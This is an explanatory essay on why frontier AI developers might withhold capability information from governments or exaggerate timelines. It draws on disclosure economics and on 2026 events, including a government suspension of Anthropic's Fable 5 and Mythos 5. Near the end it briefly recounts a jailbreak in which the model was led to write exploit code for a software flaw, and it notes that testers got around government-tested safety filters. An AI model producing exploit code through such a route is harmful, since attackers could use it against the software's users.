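# Why AI Developers Might Hide Progress from Governments and the Military, and How Far Their Timeline Claims Can Be Trusted

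## What developers know before governments do

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have their newest systems for weeks or months before anyone outside can use them, and during that time governments depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them. Some observers suspect that a developer close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work) would hide this from regulators or the armed forces. Others suspect that developers exaggerate what is coming to raise money. Both suspicions depend on how much a developer knows that others don't, and for how long.

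### From training to release

A frontier model begins with a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. Staff test it along the way and start using it for their own work, which is called internal deployment. Eventually the company sells access, publishes the weights, or does neither. These stages overlap a good deal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into software, while still developing it.

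While a model is being trained, only the developer's staff know how it is going, and some know more than others. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, but not all of it, because companies compartmentalize projects. He adds that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it. A developer's knowledge is therefore often split among a few teams.

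Outside testers tend to get access to models late and for a short time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had three weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and that the testers found ways around them. Access to safeguards, however, tells a government little about what the next model can do.

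Once a model is in use inside the company, outsiders mostly see documents that the company writes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, shows the limits of relying on them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored near the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Reviewers who read such a survey have no way to rerun it.

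Regulators get periodic summaries under a few new laws, including California's, but the public waits longer. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The one published on 14 August 2026 covers events only up to 15 July, a delay that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought long at the current pace. An event on 16 July could therefore take between four and seven months to appear in the next report.

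It is harder to establish what the armed forces know. Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes American policymakers as unable to track the capabilities emerging inside private companies. The only regular access it mentions is through CAISI, a civilian office whose tests were voluntary and took place shortly before release. A defence department can presumably learn more as a customer, though customers normally see the product on offer and not the model behind it.

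Developers may also tell some parts of government and not others. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would tell the White House and few others. He reasons that a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. He cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

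Releasing a model narrows the gap between what its developer knows and what governments know, but does not close it. The company usually publishes test results in a system card, and customers get the model with its safety filters on. Staff may keep a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, inside the company.

### How long the gap lasts

Release lag is the time between a developer first having a capability internally and announcing or releasing it. In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo put it at roughly three to nine months, but he called this a guess and gave no method. A few dated cases allow a rough check of his estimate.

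| System | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training run | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI's voice generator) | Completion, late 2022 | Made public, early 2024 | Over a year | Apollo Research |
| o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) | Existence by November 2023, as "Q*" | Release, September 2024 | 10 months | Shlegeris |
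| GPT-5 | Start of METR's access | Release, August 2025 | 3 weeks at least | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal access, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |

The intervals for the older cases are within Kokotajlo's range or above it, and the interval for Mythos Preview is well below. But the intervals start at different events, and the GPT-5 figure is only a minimum, since OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for much longer. The table also includes only cases whose dates somebody disclosed, so it leaves out any that stayed secret.

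The length of the interval also depends on which event marks its end. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks but gave it only to a small set of partners, so a regulator reading the announcement and a business hoping to use the model would measure different lags. Downloadable weights can come even later. OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The paper recommends recording separate dates for announcement, hosted access, weights and actual use.

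Nobody seems to have measured release lag systematically across developers. The closest thing to a later estimate is Shlegeris's, though it measures something different. He imagines seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months, and asks how large n must be for this to be as valuable to him as an employee's access to one company's private information. His answer is 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he ran no proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the number. The estimate covers safety practice and research methods as well as model capability, and the comparison is with a well-connected researcher who already hears rumours. A legislator's aide would presumably be further behind.

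*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI skill at finding and fixing software flaws, counts the months between when any system, however restricted, first reached a given standard and when a publicly available system matched it. For competent work, the gap was at most seven months on every task. For expert work, it was about nine months on finding and confirming flaws. These figures measure how long a capability stays exclusive. They are consistent with Kokotajlo's range but don't confirm it, because the public system that catches up may come from another company, and the count starts when evidence of the capability appears, which can be well after the developer first had it.

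Shlegeris thinks competition has shortened the lag between internal and public models, since OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. He expects the lag to grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead. Even if the lag stays constant in months, the difference in ability can grow. AI Frontiers cites METR's estimate, as of August 2025, that the length of software task a model can finish half the time doubles about every seven months. On that trend, an internal system L months ahead would handle tasks 2^(L/7) times as long as the public one could, or about 1.35 times as long at three months and 2.4 times at nine. If the doubling time halves, those factors rise to about 1.8 and nearly 6.

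### Why a system that nobody sells still matters

Unlike most products, an AI model that can write software and run experiments is useful to its maker from the first day, before anyone buys it, because its maker can use it to help build more AI models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest early treatment of internal deployment. The report, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines the term as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. It lists three ways such a system may differ from one on sale: it may run with weaker safeguards, some people or other AI systems may have privileged access to it, and the company may use it for work that no customer could give it, above all AI research. Apollo Research's summary of the report describes this last use as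 a loop in which the model helps to build a better model, which the company then uses as a researcher to build the next.

From this they derive two incentives for developers to keep their best systems internal. AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work might be worth more used internally than sold. And if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the gains, selling access along the way helps its competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use also affects outsiders because it shapes later public releases. The choices a company makes internally now determine which products exist next year and how soon.

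The argument is stronger than the evidence Apollo had for it in April 2025. Stix and colleagues say they found few cases, and two of them don't show a company keeping an AI research system to itself. One was an ordinary in-house Meta tool for generating software tests. Another was Voice Engine, which OpenAI held back out of caution, a decision the researchers commend.

Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff averaged a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. That figure is self-reported, and it does not mean research went four times faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was more capable than anything it sold. The company was using it heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plan to release it. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger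 "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to ship. That may well be the whole explanation, but Model 2 would still be speeding up its developer's work without ever reaching a customer.

Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants also said that the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about results could make secrecy harder. Whether the leading company keeps its models internal depends largely on whether it is far enough ahead to do without the revenue from selling them.

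Which models count as internally deployed depends on the definition. Under Apollo's, a model stops counting on the day it goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues object that the same model may keep training its successors inside the company, with access no customer has. They count any model doing privileged work on the developer's research or infrastructure, whether or not the public can use it too. Their definition is better for assessing what governments don't know, because an official can try out a public model and still have no idea what it is doing inside the company that made it.

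### Silence, concealment and falsehood

A government can be unaware of a developer's progress without having been deceived. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that can find serious flaws in banking software. If the company says nothing because it never discusses unfinished products, that is ordinary confidentiality. If it publishes the model's general coding scores but omits its ability to find these flaws, or briefs investors but not the bank regulator, that is selective disclosure. It is concealment only if the company keeps the ability from the regulator because the regulator would act differently if it knew. If an executive tells the regulator that no such model exists, that is a false statement.

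False statements, concealment and selective disclosure require different proof. Comparing a statement with later records can show that it was false. Concealment looks the same as ordinary confidentiality from outside, because both involve saying nothing. They differ in motive, which memos and witnesses sometimes reveal but release dates rarely do. Selective disclosure is hard to judge because every announcement omits something. A useful test is whether the missing information would have changed what the audience did.

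Whether silence counts as concealment also depends on whom it is meant to keep uninformed. A company that keeps a training method quiet so that rivals won't copy it is concealing it from the rivals, not from officials, even though officials don't learn of it either. Kokotajlo predicts several motives for secrecy among the leaders of a future AGI project. One is fear that competitors would race harder, which is a reason to hide progress from rivals. Only the fear of being shut down or slowed would be a reason to hide it from a government.

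Developers have respectable reasons to delay releasing a model. Safety testing takes time, and a rushed release is what most critics want least. Developers also have to guard against theft. AI Frontiers recounts a 2023 intrusion in which a hacker obtained details of how OpenAI's researchers design their models, and a 2025 slip by a US government employee that exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for more openness but concedes that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection. Computing power is also short, and serving a very large model to millions of people uses chips that the company needs for training. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep such models back for cost reasons and sell cheaper ones trained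 from them.

These are good reasons not to sell a model or publish its details, but weaker reasons not to tell a government that it exists. A chip shortage is no reason to avoid a confidential briefing, and neither is an unfinished safety test, except that early results may be wrong. The risk of theft is some reason, because each person briefed could leak the information (the xAI slip came from a government employee). METR compares the problem to handling a newly found software flaw, which the finder reports to those who can fix it before making it public. A developer that briefs officials privately before saying anything in public is following that practice. If it doesn't tell officials either, its silence needs a further explanation, which may simply be that it has no duty to report.

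The same companies that say little about their current systems talk openly about future ones. Stix and colleagues could easily quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic forecasting AGI, or something near it, within about five years, but struggled to find out what those companies were running internally. Developers have a reason to understate what their systems do today, because regulators can respond by testing or restricting them. They also have a reason to overstate what their systems will do later, because investors pay for future capabilities and no one can check a forecast until its date arrives.

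## When silence pays and when exaggeration pays

In the early 1980s economists worked out when a company reveals what it knows. They were studying salesmen and share prices, but the theory also fits a developer that knows what its system can do and a regulator that doesn't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two extremes that most of this work studies: verifiable disclosure, where a company can keep quiet but can't lie, and cheap talk, where it can say anything at no direct cost. A test result that a government laboratory can reproduce is verifiable. A forecast of AGI within five years is cheap talk because nobody can check it until the five years have passed.

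### Why silence ought to fail

Saying nothing can fail to hide what a company knows, because others may infer the worst from its silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows this with the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have promised "at least three". A label promising at least six must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller foresees this reasoning and states the true number.

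Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Students above 2.9 then reveal their grades too, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and the process continues until only the student with the lowest grade has no reason to reveal it.

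Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something, the regulator does best to assume that whatever is withheld is very unfavourable, and the firm responds by disclosing everything.

Grossman asked whether the law has to force companies to disclose or whether a ban on lying is enough. The ban is enough where unravelling works. A regulator could ask an AI developer what its systems can do and assume the worst if it refuses to answer. This works only if providing proof places almost no burden on the developer and the regulator knows that the developer has it.

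### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a system whose capability, c, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The developer knows c and the regulator doesn't. The regulator restricts the developer in proportion to how capable it believes the system is, so if it believes c is 0.6, the restrictions reduce the developer's payoff by 0.6. The developer can prove c or stay silent, but can't lie. It wants the regulator to believe that c is low, whereas the seller in Grossman's apples example wants the buyer to believe that the value is high.

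In the first case, proof is free and every developer has it. If all developers above 0.5 kept quiet, the regulator would take silence to mean 0.75, the average of that group. A developer at 0.6 would then rather prove its level than be taken for 0.75. Once everyone below 0.75 has offered proof, the regulator takes silence to mean 0.875, and this continues up the scale until only a developer at exactly 1 has nothing to gain from proof.

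Now let proof cost k. The idea comes from Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of a manager deciding whether to reveal news to the market. As Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, sets it out, disclosure takes a fixed "proprietary cost" off the value of the firm. For an AI developer, k would include outside testers, staff time and the risk of leaking its methods. Let t be the capability at which a developer is indifferent between proof and silence. Developers above t stay silent, so the regulator takes silence to mean (1 + t)/2, halfway between t and 1. A developer at t that proves its capability bears the restriction t and also pays k. Setting the two costs equal gives:

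t + k = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2k

At k = 0.1 the threshold is 0.8, and the top 20% of developers stay silent. At k = 0.3 the threshold falls to 0.4, and the top 60% stay silent. Once k reaches 0.5, no developer proves anything. The most capable developers hide because the loss from proof grows with the system's capability, while the loss from silence is the same for every developer.

Silence can survive even when proof is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release wouldn't hurt the company's future earnings. One answer, in Smith's account, is that shareholders can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. Suppose that half of all developers have no evidence about their system's capability, perhaps because they haven't finished testing it. These developers have to stay silent, and their average capability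 is 0.5. Among the half with evidence, those above some threshold t choose silence, and their average is (1 + t)/2. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it takes silence to mean their combined average, weighted by size:

[½ × ½ + ½(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [½ + ½(1 − t)] = (2 − t²)/(4 − 2t)

Because proof is free, a developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when this average equals t. That gives t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The top 41% of developers with evidence keep it to themselves. More generally, if a share p of developers lack evidence, the threshold is 1/(1 + √p).

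| Situation | Developers with evidence who stay silent | Capability the regulator assumes when it hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Free proof, all have evidence | None below 1 | 1 |
| Proof costs 0.1, all have evidence | Top 20% | 0.90 |
| Proof costs 0.3, all have evidence | Top 60% | 0.70 |
| Free proof, 10% lack evidence | Top 24% | 0.76 |
| Free proof, 50% lack evidence | Top 41% | 0.59 |

A little doubt about whether evidence exists helps the most capable developer a lot. If only one developer in ten lacks evidence, a developer with capability 1 can pass for one at 0.76, which is better for it than if proof cost 0.2. If half lack evidence, it can pass for only slightly above average.

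Silence is still poor evidence against any particular developer. In the case where half lack evidence, about 71% of the silent developers have no evidence to disclose, and only 29% are hiding it. The regulator's restrictions are right on average, at 0.5 across all developers in every row of the table. But the regulator is too lenient with the most capable systems, which are presumably the ones it most wants to catch, and too strict with others.

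Smith concludes that because the average never changes, money that firms spend on proof is a pure loss to them, so a firm that could commit in advance would choose never to disclose. Developers that don't yet know how capable their next system will be might therefore all prefer an industry custom of saying little, though those that turn out to have weak systems would later want to break it.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

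Smith suggests a rule for choosing between the two explanations of silence. When managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason. When outsiders can't tell whether managers have it, as with drug trials whose results arrive at unknown times, Dye's explanation may fit better. Frontier developers seem to fit both cases. Officials can be sure that a developer knows how large its latest system is and how well it writes software, but not that the developer has tested whether the system can help design a pathogen.

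Dye's theory also assumes that evidence is missing by chance, but a developer can choose not to run a test. It has some reason to skip the test if a bad result would bring restrictions and the lack of a result wouldn't. A developer that does run the test may get an unclear answer, and *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows how a seller can exploit this by announcing good results and staying silent about bad ones, so that buyers can't distinguish bad results from inconclusive ones. Tests of AI systems give developers ample opportunity to do this, since the same system can pass or fail depending on the tools and the number of attempts that testers allow it.

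The worked example also makes the more doubtful assumption that a developer can prove its exact capability. Grossman's seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples by showing six. To prove that it holds at most six, he has to empty the box and persuade the buyer that it has no false bottom. A developer reassuring a regulator has the harder task of proving an upper limit. A single success shows that a system has an ability, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions. The developer would also have to show that it has no stronger system elsewhere in the company.

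If developers could prove only "at least" claims, unravelling would never start in the worked example. Any proof would raise the regulator's estimate, so no developer would offer one, and the regulator would keep assuming 0.5 for everyone. A regulator that treated silence as guilt would punish weak developers for not proving a weakness they had no way to prove. Unravelling would still work for investors, as it does for people buying apples, because investors want high capability and "at least" claims can prove it. A developer can therefore convince investors that it is strong much more easily than it can convince a regulator that it is weak.

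Developers also may not know whether a given official will see a powerful system as a danger to restrict or as a national asset. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), run by Columbia Law School, argues that this uncertainty alone isn't enough to keep a company quiet, because a company that cared only about the average outcome would still disclose. A company stays silent when it also dislikes risk and silence has the more predictable result. That seems a fair description of a developer that one hostile official could delay for months.

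Developers also have some reasons to be candid. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, and according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, they do so more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late. AI developers face the same regulators with each new system, so a reputation for candour should be useful to them too. It would be less useful to a developer that expected its next system to put it beyond the reach of rivals and regulators.

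A regulator can also reward candour directly by taking r off the restrictions on any developer that proves its capability. When the obstacle is the cost of proof, k, the threshold becomes 1 − 2(k − r), and a reward equal to k is enough to bring everyone forward. At k = 0.1, that is a tenth of the heaviest restriction. Overcoming doubt about whether evidence exists takes a much larger reward. If every developer with evidence came forward, the regulator would assume that a silent developer had no evidence and was of average capability, 0.5. The most capable developer would then come forward only if the reward were at least 0.5, or half the heaviest restriction, even if very few developers lacked evidence. A smaller reward would be enough if the regulator knew that every developer had run the tests.

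The numbers in this example are illustrative and should not be taken as estimates. Verrecchia, who helped start the field, surveyed it in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) and found no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each examine a small piece of the problem. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If evidence is costly or may not exist, and if regulators respond to capability by restricting it, the developers with the most advanced capabilities have the most reason not to disclose them. Actual penalties may be smaller or less predictable than the example assumes, which would weaken that reason.

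### When talk costs nothing

Most of what developers say in public isn't proof of anything, since an executive can tell an interviewer that the next system will be astonishing without having to back it up. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such remarks can still be informative, contrary to the common view. In its example, a worker named Sally tells an employer how able she is. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will say she is able either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

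In the intermediate case, Sally wants to exaggerate, but only a little, because she doesn't want to be given a job she can't do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the speaker then divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The closer the interests of speaker and listener, the more informative the talk can be.

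The same arithmetic works for a developer and its investors. Let c again be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and suppose that investors value the company at whatever capability they expect. The developer would like them to believe c + b, somewhat more than the truth, but not so much that it then misses every target. Suppose that it dislikes falling short of its preferred valuation exactly as much as overshooting it. It has two descriptions to choose from, "promising" and "extraordinary", and developers below some cutoff x use the weaker word. Investors value a promising company at x/2 and an extraordinary one at (1 + x)/2. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent, so the valuation it wants must lie halfway between these:

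x + b = x/2 + 1/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

If b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The 70 per cent of developers above it call their systems "extraordinary", and investors who hear the word assume a capability of 0.65. A developer at 0.35 also says "extraordinary", because investors would take "promising" to mean 0.15. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no cutoff and the words carry no information.

Investors in this example expect exaggeration and allow for it, so the developers as a group gain nothing from it. Each developer still has to exaggerate, because investors would underrate one that used modest language. Exaggeration raises more money overall only if some investors take the claims at face value. Some probably do. Farrell and Rabin think that people generally question each other's statements less, and lie less, than the theory implies.

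If a developer always wants the regulator to believe in the lowest possible capability, its unsupported assurances are as uninformative as Sally's claims about the better-paid job. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result that when the interests of speaker and listener are exactly opposed, talk has no more effect than babbling. But the interests of developers and regulators aren't exactly opposed. Neither wants a catastrophe, and a developer frightened by its own system might welcome help. A regulator therefore has more reason to believe unsupported alarm than unsupported reassurance, provided the alarm isn't meant for somebody else.

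### What each audience should believe

Developers usually speak to several audiences at once. The table below shows what a developer would want each audience to believe, judging by how that audience can help or harm it.

| Audience | What it can give or take | Belief wanted about current systems | Belief wanted about future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Capital | Ahead of rivals and ready to earn money | AGI is close, and this company will reach it first |
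| Recruits | Scarce skill | More advanced inside the company than outside | The most important work available, in responsible hands |
| Customers | Revenue | Reliable and safe to build on | Improving steadily, so switching would be a mistake |
| Legislators | Laws, subsidies, permits | Useful, and safe under existing rules | Important enough to support, and easy to damage with bad laws |
| Regulators | Tests, delays, restrictions | Below any level that calls for action | Gradual, and under the developer's control |
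| Military | Contracts, or interference | Good enough to buy, but no reason to take control | Ahead of foreign rivals, and available when needed |

The clearest conflict is between what a developer wants investors to believe and what it wants regulators to believe. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states is true and two listeners who each choose between two actions. Adding the second listener can make the speaker more honest or less. For example, a firm wants to seem profitable to bond-raters but poor to its union, so neither can believe what the firm says in private. When the firm speaks publicly, these incentives oppose each other and it may tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

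Whether an AI developer tells the truth in public can depend on how much a weak developer gains from funding. Suppose a developer is either strong or weak. Investors fund it, and the regulator restricts it, only if they believe it is strong. Restrictions lower its payoff by 3. Funding is worth 5 to a strong developer but only 2 to a weak one, which will soon disappoint its backers and may face action under securities law. A strong developer that publicly says it is strong gets 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 0 if it claims to be weak. A weak developer that claims to be strong gets 2 − 3 = −1, but it gets 0 if it admits it is weak, so both types do best by telling the truth. If funding is worth 4 to a weak developer, because its backers take years to notice, the false claim yields 4 − 3 = 1. Every developer then claims to be strong, so investors and the regulator learn nothing from the claim.

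So investors and regulators both gain if patient investors become impatient, or if restrictions are heavy enough to deter false boasts. Even heavier restrictions can backfire, because at a cost of 6 even a strong developer would rather claim to be weak, and the regulator would again learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases where the presence of one audience prevents communication that would have worked in private with the other.

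A developer may do best by being vague if investors would fund it and the regulator would leave it alone based on what they already believe. In the example with honest developers, a strong developer that says nothing definite gets the full 5 and a weak one gets 2, both more than they would get by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two candidates for one promotion in the firm by not revealing who will get it. An AI company that speaks warmly of "transformative progress" without saying what its current system can do is in a similar position.

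Public statements constrain a developer only when its audiences care about the same fact. Developers can also avoid this constraint by making claims about different dates. A developer can tell investors that AGI is three years away and tell a regulator that today's system poses little risk without contradicting itself, even if both audiences hear both statements. This may partly explain why Stix and colleagues found forecasts easier to obtain than facts about current systems.

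The same conflict can arise with checkable evidence. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news helps a firm but also makes another party more likely to do something that harms it. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results. By analogy, an AI developer would publish steady gains on ordinary tests but omit its failures, which would worry investors, and its most startling successes, which would worry a regulator.

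Some laboratory evidence suggests that a second audience matters. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this sort, with one sender and several receivers. Players passed on more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages, and adding an audience changed what the sender told the original one. Executives have billions at stake, lawyers and plenty of practice, so they may behave differently from laboratory players.

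### Are warnings of danger advertising?

AI executives often warn that their own products could cause disaster. This looks like the opposite of hiding capability from regulators, and many critics think the warnings are really aimed at investors. Technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress people with money. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), also thinks the warnings promote the technology's power.

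Critics describe several ways this could work. The simplest is that anything able to end civilisation must be very powerful, and so worth buying. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* also cites persuasion research going back to the 1940s, which found that people who admit the weaknesses of their case can be more convincing, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. A company that admits its product is dangerous seems honest, so audiences may trust its other claims. The column also mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced Mythos Preview.

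Warnings might also help developers with regulators, as Shannon Vallor, a professor of the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, argues in El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026). She says that presenting AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless, as if they could turn only to the companies. Officials who felt that way might leave the problem to the developers. Seymour adds that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

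OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic for "fear-based marketing", according to Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*, a Bulgarian news report. The report also cites his own 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

The companies reply that they are simply warning people about what is coming. A motive to say something doesn't make it false, and a company can profit from a warning that it sincerely believes. El Mostrador reports that Anthropic, asked about such criticism, pointed to posts by other organisations that supported its claims about Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. The Straits Times column treats the warnings as marketing but calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling", since the model had found previously unknown flaws in several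 operating systems. Claims about software flaws can be checked, but a claim that AI has some percentage chance of killing everyone within ten years can't be checked in time to be useful.

The advertising theory also explains poorly why people with nothing to sell warn about AI. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, and applies it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. His resignation makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote the company. Jones's complaint that Coxon offered no evidence and little detail about how this would happen is more convincing. Marx's essay was paired with one by Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author who argued that the threat is real. Critics can find other motives for outsiders, such as attention or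 book sales, but those motives don't show that AI companies planned the warnings as advertisements.

A warning also carries risks that an ordinary boast doesn't, because regulators hear it and it gives them a reason to act. In the terms of Farrell and Gibbons, a developer that wanted only to impress investors would do better to promise them cures and profits. Customers may not like warnings either, and Jones thinks that repeated alarms are making the public more suspicious of the companies' claims. But developers can reduce these risks by proposing their preferred remedy along with the warning, rather than inviting others to choose one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a scheme to fix software flaws with selected partners, and in the same week OpenAI published its own proposals for dealing with lost jobs.

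GPT-2 shows how hard it can be to judge motives afterwards. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of this language model, citing possible misuse. According to the Straits Times, its eventual release led to little except more curiosity about the company. Dnes.bg reports that Altman has since acknowledged that the fears were unfounded. Critics see a publicity stunt, but a sincere precaution that proved unnecessary would have looked the same.

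The critics are probably right that warnings help to sell AI, but their case that the warnings are insincere is weaker. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview is evidence against the worked example, in which a developer near the top of the scale would have kept quiet. Anthropic had to consider customers, investors and software companies as well as regulators, and it could prove its claims by pointing to actual flaws. Those considerations give a company much less reason to disclose an ability that would alarm a regulator and impress nobody else.

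## What a developer risks by telling regulators

Officials who learn of a powerful new AI system can ask to test it, ask the developer to delay it or limit who gets it, order the developer to withdraw it, or write new rules for everyone. Between April and August 2026 the US government did all of these, largely in response to Anthropic's Mythos models. The most drastic step came in June, when the government made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

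### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which require a company to get permission before sending certain technology abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the government counts giving any foreign national access to a model as an export, even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. on 12 June it had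 switched off both models for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model before.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call about something else, but Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

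The jailbreak seems to have been minor. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight older models, some its own and some its competitors', and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

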